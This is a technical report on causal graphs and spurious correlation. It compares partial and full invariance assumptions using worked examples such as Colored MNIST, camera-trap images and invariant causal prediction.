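# Partial and full invariance assumptions in causal models of spurious correlation, and which real distribution shifts fit each

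## Background: spurious correlations, environments and causal graphs

A machine learning model predicts one quantity from others using correlations in its training data. Researchers call such a correlation spurious when it holds where the data came from but weakens, vanishes or reverses elsewhere. A model that relies on a spurious correlation can do well on test data from the same source and then fail in a new hospital, country or year. Some researchers describe these failures with causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, and use them to work out which relationships should still hold in a new setting.

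The usual illustration of spurious correlation is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A neural network learns to sort photographs of cows and camels, in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network does well on its training pictures by labelling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, but then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

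Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, found a similar failure in a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow in a pasture correctly with 99% confidence, but for a cow on a beach its top five labels included "Water" and "Seashore" and no animal. Their main experiment used pictures from camera traps, motion-triggered cameras fixed at one spot in the wild. A classifier of 15 kinds of animal had an error rate of 19.06% on new pictures from its training locations and 41.04% on pictures from other locations in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal cut these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first. Since cropping removes most of the scenery, scenery is probably not the whole explanation; lighting and camera type also differ between sites. Later papers sometimes confuse the cow example with the camera-trap experiment.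 Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, wrongly describe the 2018 experiment as a camel-versus-cow classifier. The camera-trap pictures are still used to test geographic shift, as in *WildIng* (2026).

This report uses four terms throughout. An environment, written E, is the setting a dataset comes from, such as a hospital, a year or a camera. The label, Y, is the quantity to predict, here the animal. The causal features, X_c, are the parts of the input that determine the label or keep a fixed relation to it, such as the animal's shape. The spurious features, X_s, are the parts whose correlation with the label changes between environments, such as the landscape. In the thought experiment, 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another. Pooling the two collections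 hides this difference and leaves only a strong correlation between cows and grass.

The pixels of a photograph mix shape and landscape together, but theorists usually assume that both can be recovered from the input X. Ahuja and colleagues write X as an invertible mixture of the two kinds of feature, so one function of the pixels recovers the shape and another recovers the landscape. These functions have to exist, but nobody needs to know them. Under this assumption, knowing X is the same as knowing both X_c and X_s.

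### Kinds of shift, and the goal

Covariate shift means that P(X), the distribution of inputs, changes between environments while P(Y|X), the distribution of the label given the input, stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of posts on two social platforms. The mix of posts differs, but a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on both. A Y|X shift, also called concept shift, is a change in P(Y|X). For example, the same article about a council election is local news for one city's paper but not for another's. Both shifts can occur at once.

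P(Y|X) can also change when the definition of the label stays the same. Suppose that every year, 90% of people with some infection cough and 10% of people without it do. In a winter when half the population is infected, 90% of those who cough have the infection. In a winter when 5% are infected, about 32% of those who cough have it. The probability of infection given a cough falls even though the infection causes coughs just as often as before. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) describes the same problem for a COVID-19 diagnosis model trained in the winter of 2021 and used in the winter of 2024.

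P(Y|X) can be meaningfully compared across two environments only for inputs that occur in both. If the first environment has no beach pictures, its data don't determine the probability of "cow" given a beach picture. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the standard measures of Y|X shift then become arbitrary, because they average over these undetermined values.

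*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) observes that covariate shift has received most of the attention. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to shifts in P(X) being dominant in vision and language, and describes work on Y|X shifts as still limited.

The default training method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data from all environments and picks the model with the lowest average error. That model will use the landscape whenever doing so lowers the average error, even if the link between landscape and animal differs between environments.

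Research on spurious correlation usually sets a harder target. Write R_e(f) for the average error of a model f in environment e. The aim is to find the model whose error in its worst environment is as low as possible:

min over f of ( max over e of R_e(f) )

Here e ranges over every environment where the model might be used, including ones absent from the training data. A classifier that uses only the ground and answers "cow" for pasture misses 20% of the cows in the first country and 10% in the second. It misses every cow in an environment where they all stand on beaches, and this criterion judges the classifier by that environment, even if beaches are rare.

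Without some limit on the environments, no classifier can be guaranteed to do well in all of them. Ahuja and colleagues point out that for any binary classifier, there could be an environment where every label is the opposite of the classifier's prediction, so its error there is 100%. In a related example from Cho, the new environment reverses the label probabilities for every input, so the better a model has learned the training data, the worse it does there. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption that some relation between features and label stays the same across environments. Causal graphs are a way to state such assumptions and derive their consequences.

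### The environment as a node in the graph

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause, or parent, to its effect. The arrows cannot form a cycle. An equation computes each variable from its parents and random noise. Much of the information in a graph comes from its missing arrows. If no arrow runs from A to B, changing A while holding B's parents and noise fixed does not change B.

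A causal graph can include the environment as a node. In *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016) pool datasets from different settings and add variables that record which setting each data point came from. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether violent computer games make pupils aggressive. She has data from before and after a government ban on some games, and from schools with and without measures to discourage aggression. The graph then has nodes for the ban and the school measures as well as for gaming and aggression.

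An arrow from E into a variable means that the process generating the variable may differ between environments. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) formalizes this for two populations by drawing an extra arrow into a variable whenever its equation or noise distribution differs between them. A variable without this arrow is assumed to have the same mechanism in both populations.

Much then depends on whether an arrow runs from the environment E to the label Y. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, rule this arrow out by defining E as neither a parent nor a descendant of Y (a descendant is anything reachable from Y along the arrows). They apply this definition to United Nations data in which Y is a country's fertility rate, E is its continent, and the features are nine quantities such as infant mortality and GDP per capita. The continent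 must therefore affect fertility only through other variables in the model. They call their choices debatable, with reason, since ideas about family size may well differ between continents and none of the nine features measures them. Excluding the arrow is still standard. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, also assumes that no environment alters the equation for Y.

### Reading independence off the graph

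Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds among cases with the same value of the third. Looking only at such cases is called conditioning on the third variable. D-separation is the rule for finding these independences from the graph's arrows alone, using three patterns of arrows.

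The first is the chain, A → B → C, in which conditioning on B closes the path between A and C. For example, rain makes the road wet, and a wet road lengthens braking distance, so rain predicts braking distance. But if rain affects braking only by wetting the road, a driver who already knows how wet the road is can't predict braking distance any better by knowing that it rained.

In a fork, A ← B → C, the middle variable is a common cause. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and sunburn, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. The correlation disappears among equally hot days. Here too, conditioning on the middle variable closes the path.

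In a collider, A → B ← C, by contrast, the path between A and C is closed by default, and conditioning on B opens it. People tend to find this surprising, so a numerical example is useful.

Suppose a car fails to start exactly when its battery is flat or its tank is empty. Each fault occurs on 10% of mornings, independently of the other. Out of 1,000 mornings, the car fails to start on 190: 90 with only a flat battery, 90 with only an empty tank, and 10 with both.

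| Mornings considered | Number | With a flat battery | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, tank empty | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All, fuel in tank | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Car fails, tank empty | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Car fails, fuel in tank | 90 | 90 | 100% |

Over all mornings, the battery is flat 10% of the time, whatever the fuel gauge reads. On mornings when the car will not start, the chance of a flat battery is 100 in 190, or about 53%, and the gauge reading changes it. If there is fuel in the tank, the battery must be flat. If the tank is empty, that already accounts for the failure, and the chance of a flat battery falls back to 10%. Statisticians call this explaining away. The two faults become dependent without any change to the car, because the second half of the table leaves out the mornings when neither was present.

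Conditioning on a consequence of the collider has a similar but usually weaker effect. Suppose the owner is late for work whenever the car fails and on 10% of other mornings. Among late mornings, the battery is flat on 10% of those with an empty tank and about 53% of those with fuel, a narrower gap than the 10% and 100% among mornings when the car fails.

Longer paths follow the same rules. In the definition that Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give, a set of variables S blocks a path if either of two conditions holds:

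- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S;
- the path contains a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S.

If S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S, whatever equations the arrows represent. An open path, however, does not guarantee dependence. In an example from Cho, one variable affects another by two routes of equal strength and opposite sign, so the effects cancel. Researchers who want to infer graphs from data usually assume that such cancellations do not occur, an assumption called faithfulness.

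With E in the graph, we can use the same rule to tell when the environment carries information about the label. If the continent affects fertility only through infant mortality, the path is a chain, and conditioning on infant mortality closes it. If there is a second path through GDP per capita, we have to condition on both. If there is a direct arrow from continent to fertility, no choice of features will close it. A feature can also be a collider between E and Y. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) allows some features to be effects of both the label and the environment, as when a disease and a hospital's equipment both affect a test reading.

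Cho draws the environment as a collider rather than a cause, with arrows running into it from the input and the label. Collecting data in one environment then amounts to conditioning on a common effect. For example, a photograph with a bird in it and a branch near the bottom edge was probably taken in a forest, so selecting only forest photographs makes branches predict birds. Cho concedes that this view takes "a bit of mental contortion", but it suits cases where the correlation comes from how somebody selected the data.

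Cho also reports a looser use of the word "spurious", for any dependence along an open non-causal path, such as the one between ice cream sales and sunburn. Yet if that correlation were the same in every town, a forecaster could safely use ice cream sales to predict sunburn. Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Their definition is the one that matters for prediction in new environments.

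It also lets us use the graph rules to define "staying the same". The distribution of the label Y given some set of features is the same in every environment exactly when Y is independent of the environment E given those features, at least for feature values that all the environments share. We must still choose whether to assume that the label's distribution is fixed given the causal features alone, P(Y|X_c), or given the causal and spurious features together, P(Y|X_c, X_s).

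## The two assumptions and the graphs behind them

Partial invariance fixes the label's distribution given the causal features alone:

P(Y | X_c, E = e) = P(Y | X_c, E = e′) for all environments e and e′

In symbols, this is Y ⊥ E | X_c, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Under partial invariance, if 75% of the animals with a certain blurry outline are cows in one country, then 75% are cows in every country. The share of cows among pictures that have this outline and also show pasture may still differ between countries.

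Full invariance fixes the label's distribution given both kinds of feature:

P(Y | X_c, X_s, E = e) = P(Y | X_c, X_s, E = e′) for all environments e and e′

or Y ⊥ E | (X_c, X_s). Now the share of cows has to be the same in every country among pictures that agree in both outline and landscape. It may still differ among pictures that agree only in outline.

Neither assumption implies the other, although the names suggest that full invariance includes partial invariance. Stating partial invariance requires sorting the features into causal and spurious ones. Full invariance can be stated without this, because knowing the input X is the same as knowing X_c and X_s together, so the assumption just means that P(Y|X) is the same everywhere.

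### From graph to assumption

To see which assumption a causal graph supports, we list every path between the label Y and the environment E. We then check whether conditioning on X_c alone closes them all, and whether conditioning on both X_c and X_s does. An open path does not guarantee dependence, so "fails" below means "fails unless effects happen to cancel".

Graph (a) is X_c → Y → X_s ← E. The spurious feature is anti-causal, meaning it is an effect of the label. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, give the example of predicting the spread of a disease. Vaccination rates affect the spread, and both the spread and the season affect how much people cough. The only path between Y and E is Y → X_s ← E, where X_s is a collider. Conditioning on X_c leaves this path closed, so partial invariance holds, but conditioning on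 X_s as well opens it, so full invariance fails. This is explaining away again, since a given amount of coughing is weaker evidence of the disease in a season when people cough anyway.

Arjovsky and colleagues work through a version of this graph with continuous variables, in which a feature X₁ causes Y, and Y causes a second feature X₂. They set both the variance of X₁ and the variance of the noise in Y to 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. When X₂ is added, the coefficients of X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Strictly speaking, even partial invariance fails here, because Y is noisier around its mean in the second environment. Only the mean of Y given X₁ stays the same, which is all that many papers on the subject require. For a yes-or-no label, a fixed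 mean is equivalent to partial invariance, because the mean determines the whole distribution.

In graph (b), Y ← X_c → X_s ← E, the spurious feature X_s is linked to the label Y only through X_c. In Salaudeen and Koyejo's hospital readmission example, the severity of a patient's illness affects both the chance of readmission and the length of stay, which also differs between hospitals. The path from Y to E runs through a fork at X_c and a collider at X_s. Conditioning on X_s opens the collider, but conditioning on X_c closes the fork, which is enough to block the path, so both assumptions hold.

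Graph (c) adds a hidden variable U that affects both the label and the spurious feature: X_c → Y ← U → X_s ← E. For example, a patient's income might affect both recovery and type of insurance, while the state the patient lives in also affects the type of insurance. As in graph (a), X_s is a collider on the path between Y and E, so partial invariance holds and full invariance fails. But if U and the environment both affect X_c, then X_c is also a collider, and conditioning on it opens the path Y ← U → X_c ← E, so partial invariance fails too.

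In graph (d), X_c → Y ← X_s ← E, the spurious feature affects the label. This can happen when people label blurred pictures partly by the background, a case that Ahuja and colleagues mention. The chain Y ← X_s ← E stays open after conditioning on X_c, so partial invariance fails. Full invariance holds because conditioning on X_s blocks the chain.

Calling a feature "spurious" when it causes the label is a mistake if X_s and X_c are unrelated to each other. P(Y|X_s) is then the same in every environment and P(Y|X_c) is not, so X_c is missing a cause. The name makes more sense if the environment also changes how often a given landscape appears with a given animal, because the correlation between landscape and label then varies even though the annotators' habits don't.

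Graph (e) covers two cases, E → Y and E → U → Y with U hidden. No feature lies on either path, so conditioning on the input cannot close them, and both assumptions fail. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) describes a model that predicts heart disease from obesity and is then used at a rehabilitation centre with many former smokers. Smokers tend to be thinner and to have more heart disease, so the probability of heart disease given a patient's weight is different there. If the records included smoking, conditioning on it would close the path. Srivastava and colleagues draw the arrow from smoking to the environment, because smoking affects which patients end up in which dataset. This makes the path a fork instead of a chain, but both assumptions still fail.

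| Graph | Path between Y and E | Given X_c | Given X_c and X_s | Partial invariance | Full invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) X_c → Y → X_s ← E | Y → X_s ← E | closed | open | holds | fails |
| (b) Y ← X_c → X_s ← E | Y ← X_c → X_s ← E | closed | closed | holds | holds |
| (c) X_c → Y ← U → X_s ← E, U hidden | Y ← U → X_s ← E | closed | open | holds | fails |
| (d) X_c → Y ← X_s ← E | Y ← X_s ← E | open | closed | fails | holds |
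| (e) E → Y, or E → U → Y with U hidden | the same | open | open | fails | fails |

Adding an arrow E → X_c to any of these graphs doesn't change which assumptions the graph satisfies. The new paths, such as E → X_c → Y, all pass through X_c to its effects, so conditioning on X_c blocks them. One environment may therefore have more cows than another, or cows of different breeds, without violating either assumption.

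That is true only if X_c is a cause of the label. Salaudeen and Koyejo also consider a graph in which it is an effect, X_c ← Y → X_s ← E, as when a doctor infers a disease from two symptoms and only one of them varies with the season. The result is the same as for graph (a). But adding an arrow E → X_c to this graph would make X_c a collider between Y and E, so partial invariance would fail. It would also fail if the disease became more common, as with the infection and the cough in the two winters.

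In many larger graphs, the only arrow that touches Y comes from X_c. Every path from Y to the environment then passes through X_c, so both assumptions hold. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) collects four graphs from earlier work. In three of them, the label affects the spurious feature. In the fourth, the spurious feature shares a cause with the invariant one. P(Y|X_c) stays fixed in all four, but full invariance is safe to assume only in the fourth.

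### How the two assumptions are related

Graph (a) satisfies partial invariance without full invariance, and graph (d) does the reverse. As an example of graph (d), suppose a set of pictures all show the same blurred outline against either pasture or desert. Annotators in every country label 90% of the pasture pictures and 10% of the desert pictures "cow", so P(Y | X_c, X_s) is the same everywhere. In a country where half of the pictures show pasture, annotators label 50% of them "cow". In a country where 80% show pasture, the share is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. P(Y | X_c), the probability of the label given only the outline, therefore differs between the two countries.

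Redundancy connects the two assumptions. A spurious feature is redundant if it adds no information about the label beyond what the causal features provide, meaning that Y ⊥ X_s | X_c within every environment. In graph (b), for instance, the length of stay doesn't help predict readmission once we know how ill the patient is.

Partial invariance and redundancy together give full invariance. For any environment e,

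P(Y | X_c, X_s, E = e) = P(Y | X_c, E = e) = P(Y | X_c)

The first step uses redundancy in environment e, and the second uses partial invariance. The final expression does not contain e, so the first expression cannot depend on e either.

Does the reverse hold? If both assumptions are true, must the spurious feature be redundant? Not if nothing about it ever changes, since two identical environments satisfy both assumptions trivially. So suppose that P(X_s|X_c) differs between two environments, and let X_s have two values, 0 and 1. Fix a value x_c of the causal features and a label y, and write

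- a for the probability of y given x_c and X_s = 1;
- b for the probability of y given x_c and X_s = 0;
- r₁ and r₂ for the probability that X_s = 1 given x_c, in environments 1 and 2.

By full invariance, a and b are the same in both environments. Averaging over the two values of X_s gives

P(Y = y | x_c, E = e) = r_e · a + (1 − r_e) · b = b + r_e · (a − b)

By partial invariance, this has to be the same in both environments. Subtracting one from the other leaves

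(r₁ − r₂) · (a − b) = 0

Since r₁ and r₂ differ, a must equal b, so X_s makes no difference to the probability of y. If r₁ and r₂ differ for every value of the causal features, X_s is redundant for every value too.

Therefore, if a two-valued spurious feature carries extra information about the label and its distribution given X_c shifts, at least one of the two assumptions is false.

With three or more landscapes, both assumptions can hold by coincidence even though the landscape is informative. Suppose that, for some fixed outline, the probability of "cow" is 20% in desert, 50% in scrub and 80% in pasture, in every country. One country has equal numbers of the three landscapes, and another has 10% desert, 80% scrub and 10% pasture. The overall share of cows is 50% in both, so both assumptions hold. Adding more environments tends to break the coincidence. In a third country with 50% desert,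 30% scrub and 20% pasture, the share is 41%, so partial invariance fails.

In general, if X_s has k values, then k environments are enough to rule out such coincidences, provided that none of their distributions of X_s given X_c is a weighted combination of the others (with negative weights allowed). *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) contains a similar condition for finding the invariant features when features are continuous and Gaussian. The differences between environments have to span every direction in which the spurious features can vary, so fewer environments may be enough if those features vary in only a few directions.

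### Labels without noise

Suppose that X_c determines Y, so that each value of the causal features has exactly one label, the same one in every environment. Then P(Y|X_c) is always 0 or 1, and once X_c is known, the landscape and the name of the country add no information about the label. Both assumptions therefore hold, whatever the graph.

The table does not apply when X_c fully determines Y. In graph (a), for example, conditioning on X_s still opens the path between Y and E, but Y is independent of E given X_c and X_s because X_c leaves no uncertainty about Y. This violates faithfulness, the assumption that variables joined by an open path are dependent.

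The rule that determines the label must be the same in every environment. If one hospital counts a blood pressure of 135 as high and another does not, blood pressure determines the label within each hospital, but the rule differs between them. The graph then has a direct arrow E → Y, and both assumptions fail even though no label is noisy.

### A worked example: Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is a test for spurious correlation that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier has to say whether a digit belongs to class 0 (the digits 0 to 4) or class 1 (5 to 9). They flip a random quarter of the correct labels, so that a digit's shape matches its label 75% of the time. Then they colour the pictures red for label 1 and green for label 0, with an error rate that depends on the environment. The colour matches the label 90% of the time in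 one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

The shape is X_c and the colour is X_s. Because the colour follows the final label, errors included, this is graph (a).

Of 1,000 pictures from the 90% environment that show a 5 or higher, 750 have label 1, and 675 of those are red. The other 250 have label 0, and 25 of those are red. So among the 700 red pictures, the share with label 1 is 675/700, or 0.96. The same calculation gives 600/650, or 0.92, in the 80% environment. In the test environment, only 75 of the 750 pictures with label 1 are red, along with 225 of the 250 with label 0, so the share is 75/300, or 0.25. Full invariance fails because the probability that a red 7 has label 1 drops from above 0.9 in training to 0.25 in the test.

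Without the colour, the share with label 1 is 750 out of 1,000 in all three environments, so partial invariance holds.

If we change the construction only so that the colour follows the shape instead of the noisy label, with the same match rates of 90%, 80% and 10%, we get graph (b). This is a simple case of the classification model that Ahuja and colleagues analyse, in which a fixed rule determines the label from the invariant features, and random noise, unrelated to any feature, then flips some of the labels. The colour now carries information only about the shape, which the classifier can already see, so red and green 7s both have label 1 with probability 0.75 in every environment.

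| Probability of label 1, given | 90% environment | 80% environment | 10% environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Colour follows the label* | | | |
| shape of class 1, red | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| shape of class 1, green | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| shape of class 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| red | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| *Colour follows the shape* | | | |
| shape of class 1, red | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| shape of class 1, green | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
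| shape of class 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| red | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The rows for colour alone assume that the two classes are equally common. In the second version, 900 out of 1,000 red pictures in the 90% environment have the shape of class 1. Of those, 675 have label 1, as do 25 of the remaining 100, so the share of red pictures with label 1 is 0.70. In the test environment it is 0.30. Full invariance protects a model that uses the shape and the colour together in the right way, but a classifier that looked only at the colour would still go wrong.

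The original version also shows why redundancy has to hold within each environment. If we pool equal numbers of pictures from the 90% and 10% environments, colour matches the label half the time. Colour then carries no information about the label in the pooled data, with or without the shape, even though it is highly informative within each environment. Partial invariance holds here and colour is redundant in the pooled data, but full invariance fails.

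Pooling can also hide which feature is invariant. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reduces Colored MNIST to two binary features and mixes the two training environments equally. It then describes another process that produces the same mixture. The label is generated from the colour and matches it 85% of the time in both environments, while the shape matches the label 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Colour is now the causal feature and shape the spurious one. Nobody can tell from the mixture which process produced it, because "causal" and "spurious" here describe what happens when the environment changes.

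### Colour from the noise, and colour from selection

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds two variants. In the "confounded" variant, the colour depends on whether the label has been flipped, not on the shape or the label itself. Red means "not flipped" and green means "flipped", with an error rate of 10%, 20% or 90% depending on the environment. The flip is a hidden common cause of label and colour, so this is graph (c).

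Given the shape of class 1 and the colour red, the probability of label 1 is 0.96, 0.92 and 0.25 in the three environments, as before. Given the shape alone, it is again 0.75 in every environment. However, if the classes are equally common, flips are now as frequent in one as in the other, so a red picture is as likely to be class 0 as class 1 in every environment. Colour alone therefore doesn't help predict the label, and it is misleading only when combined with shape. Checking each feature's correlation with the label separately would miss this.

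Their covariate-shift variant leaves the labels clean and colours each picture at random. It then keeps each picture with a probability that depends on whether its colour matches its label. In the first environment, that probability is 90% for a match and 10% for a mismatch. The other two environments use 80% and 20%, and 10% and 90%. Colour matches label in 90%, 80% and 10% of the remaining pictures, as in the original, but P(Y|X) is the same in all three environments.

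It would be natural to credit the selection step for this, but the credit belongs to the clean labels. Let p be the probability that a picture with the shape of class 1 has label 1, and let ψ be the probability of keeping a picture whose colour does not match its label. For a picture with this shape whose colour matches label 0, the 2020 paper derives

P(Y = 1 | X) = pψ / (2pψ + 1 − p − ψ)

With p = 1 this equals 1 for any ψ. With p = 0.75 it gives 0.25, 0.43 and 0.96, the same values as in the original Colored MNIST. Selecting pictures by whether their colour matches their label produces the same distribution as colouring them according to the label. The only difference between the distributions of the original and the covariate-shift variant is that the original has 25% label noise and the variant has none.

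With 1% label noise, the formula gives 0.92, 0.96 and 0.999, so full invariance is strictly false. But label 1 is still much likelier in every environment, so a classifier that only has to name the likelier class loses nothing by assuming full invariance. At 25% noise, the likelier class changes from one environment to another. How much a violation of full invariance matters therefore depends heavily on how noisy the labels are given X_c.

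### The same assumptions under other names

The literature has no agreed terms for these assumptions, and partial invariance goes by several names. Salaudeen and Koyejo call it the domain invariance property. Chen and colleagues call it an environment invariance constraint and impose it on the representation a model learns. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines a stable feature as one that satisfies Y ⊥ E | X_S, and an unstable feature as one that does not. By that definition, if X_c and X_s are unrelated in graph (d), X_s is the stable feature and X_c the unstable one. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) derives the same independence from its causal graph without naming it.

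Full invariance is usually called covariate shift. Ahuja and colleagues (2020) also call it invariance with respect to all the features, and treat it as the special case in which the invariant representation is the whole input.

Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, also assume full invariance, in a slightly different form, for images of cells that hospitals stain differently, and note that Colored MNIST violates their assumption. Under their formula, a cell has the same label probabilities whichever hospital photographs it. This amounts to full invariance only if two different cells, stained at two different hospitals, never produce the same image. If they can, the label probabilities given that image may differ between the hospitals.

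The terms fully informative invariant features (FIIF) and partially informative invariant features (PIIF), from the 2021 paper by Ahuja and colleagues, need the most care. Both assume that some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, which is roughly partial invariance. Under FIIF, the rest of the input adds no information about the label in any environment once those features are known, which is redundancy. Under PIIF, it adds information in at least one environment. The names describe how informative the invariant features are and do not directly describe whether P(Y|X) is fixed.

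FIIF implies full invariance, by the derivation above. Under PIIF, full invariance usually fails, but only because the spurious features usually shift and exact balances like the one with three landscapes are rare. Ahuja and colleagues put the original Colored MNIST under PIIF and the covariate-shift variant under FIIF. They also give the blurred pictures labelled by background as an example of PIIF, but this case does not quite fit their definition and belongs under graph (d). If the landscapes that go with a given outline differ between environments, the outline's relation to the label differs too, so the outline is no longer an invariant feature.

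Both terms are common in work on graph-structured data such as molecules. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) uses them to classify the processes that generate such data. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (2025) restates them in terms of information. Under FIIF, the spurious part of the input has no unique information about the label, though it may share some with the causal part. Under PIIF, the spurious part may be more informative about the label than the causal part, as colour is in the training environments of Colored MNIST.

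| Name | Source | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| domain invariance property | Salaudeen and Koyejo | partial invariance |
| environment invariance constraint | Chen and colleagues | partial invariance, for a learned representation |
| stable feature | *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* | a feature that satisfies partial invariance |
| covariate shift; invariance with respect to all the features | Ahuja and colleagues, 2020 | full invariance, with a changing P(X) |
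| concept shift | Robey and colleagues | failure of full invariance |
| FIIF | Ahuja and colleagues, 2021 | partial invariance with redundant spurious features, hence also full invariance |
| PIIF | Ahuja and colleagues, 2021 | partial invariance with informative spurious features, usually without full invariance |

"Partial invariance" also has a second meaning. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) uses it for features whose relation to the label is the same across some environments but not all. In the paper's example, the label is the sum of one feature, a second feature multiplied by either 1 or −1 depending on the environment, and noise. Only the first feature has the same effect in every environment, but the second is just as dependable among environments that share a sign, and the paper's method groups environments to make use of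 it. In this report's terms, the environment changes how a cause acts on the label, which is the arrow E → Y in graph (e). If X_c contains both features, neither partial nor full invariance holds across all the environments.

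## The case for partial invariance

Supporters of partial invariance start from the process that produces the label. For example, there is no obvious reason for a new season to change how a disease spreads at a given vaccination rate. Effects of the label, such as coughing, and features that share a hidden cause with it, such as a patient's type of insurance, are less dependable because the environment affects them too. Supporters therefore expect P(Y|X_c) to carry over to new environments, but generally not P(Y|X_c, X_s).

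Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, put this in terms of interventions. If we intervene on any variables other than the label, the distribution of the label given all its direct causes stays the same. They trace the idea to economics in the 1940s, where it was called autonomy and meant that replacing one equation in a system leaves the others unchanged. Their contribution was to use the idea in reverse, to search for causes by looking for predictions that stay stable.

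### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction needs data from several environments but no knowledge of what differs between them. For every subset S of the features, it tests whether Y is independent of the environment E given S. A fast version of the test fits one linear regression to the pooled data, then checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. The method returns the features that belong to every subset that passes.

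The method reports the intersection of the sets that pass because several usually do. Patel points out that the direct causes still pass after we add any features that are not descendants of the label. Smaller sets can pass too. In the graph X₁ → Y → X₂, if the environment changes the distributions of both features, only {X₁} passes, so the method reports X₁. If the environment changes only X₂, Y has the same distribution in every environment, so the empty set passes along with {X₁}. Their intersection is empty, so the method reports no causes.

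This caution limits false positives. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, and no environment acts directly on the label, the set of direct causes passes its test with probability at least 95%. When it passes, the intersection of all passing sets contains only direct causes. The probability that the method's answer includes any feature that is not a direct cause is therefore at most 5%, however many sets it tests. With only one environment, the answer is always empty, apart from testing errors. Adding environments can enlarge but never shrink the set of causes that the method could in principle identify.

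Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in experiments with knockouts than in those without, so the empty set failed. After conditioning on the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference between the two groups of experiments, so the set containing that gene passed.

Searching over subsets of features takes a lot of computation, since thirty features have more than a billion subsets. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant predictor exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and linear relationships. This roughly means that no algorithm is likely to be fast in every case. The method also needs features that could plausibly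 be causes, which single pixels are not.

### Why predict from causes alone?

An effect of the label can be very informative, so ignoring it has a price. Arjovsky and colleagues defend paying it with the linear example from the previous section, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance s
Y = X₁ + noise with variance s
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ and X₂ are two estimates of Y with independent errors. The error in X₁ has variance s, which depends on the environment, and the error in X₂ has variance 1. The best prediction of Y weights each estimate in proportion to the inverse of its error variance, so X₁ gets a weight of 1/(s+1) and X₂ gets a weight of s/(s+1).

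| | s = 1 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights on X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Mean squared error with these weights | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Best weight on X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error with X₁ alone | 1 | 4 |

ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives weights of about 0.29 and 0.71, which are not the best for either environment. More data doesn't help, because it only makes the estimates of these weights more precise. Minimizing the largest training error instead of the average doesn't help either. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to reweighting the environments, and in this example every reweighting gives X₂ a weight between 0.5 and 0.8.

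Arjovsky and colleagues allow any environment that changes the equations for X₁ and X₂, including one that sets X₂ to a million regardless of Y. If a predictor puts any nonzero weight on X₂, its error grows without limit as that constant increases, so the weight must be zero. X₁ can also take any value, so its weight must be exactly 1. Only Ŷ = X₁ has a bounded worst-case error. More generally, they state that the best worst-case predictor is the mean of the label given its direct causes.

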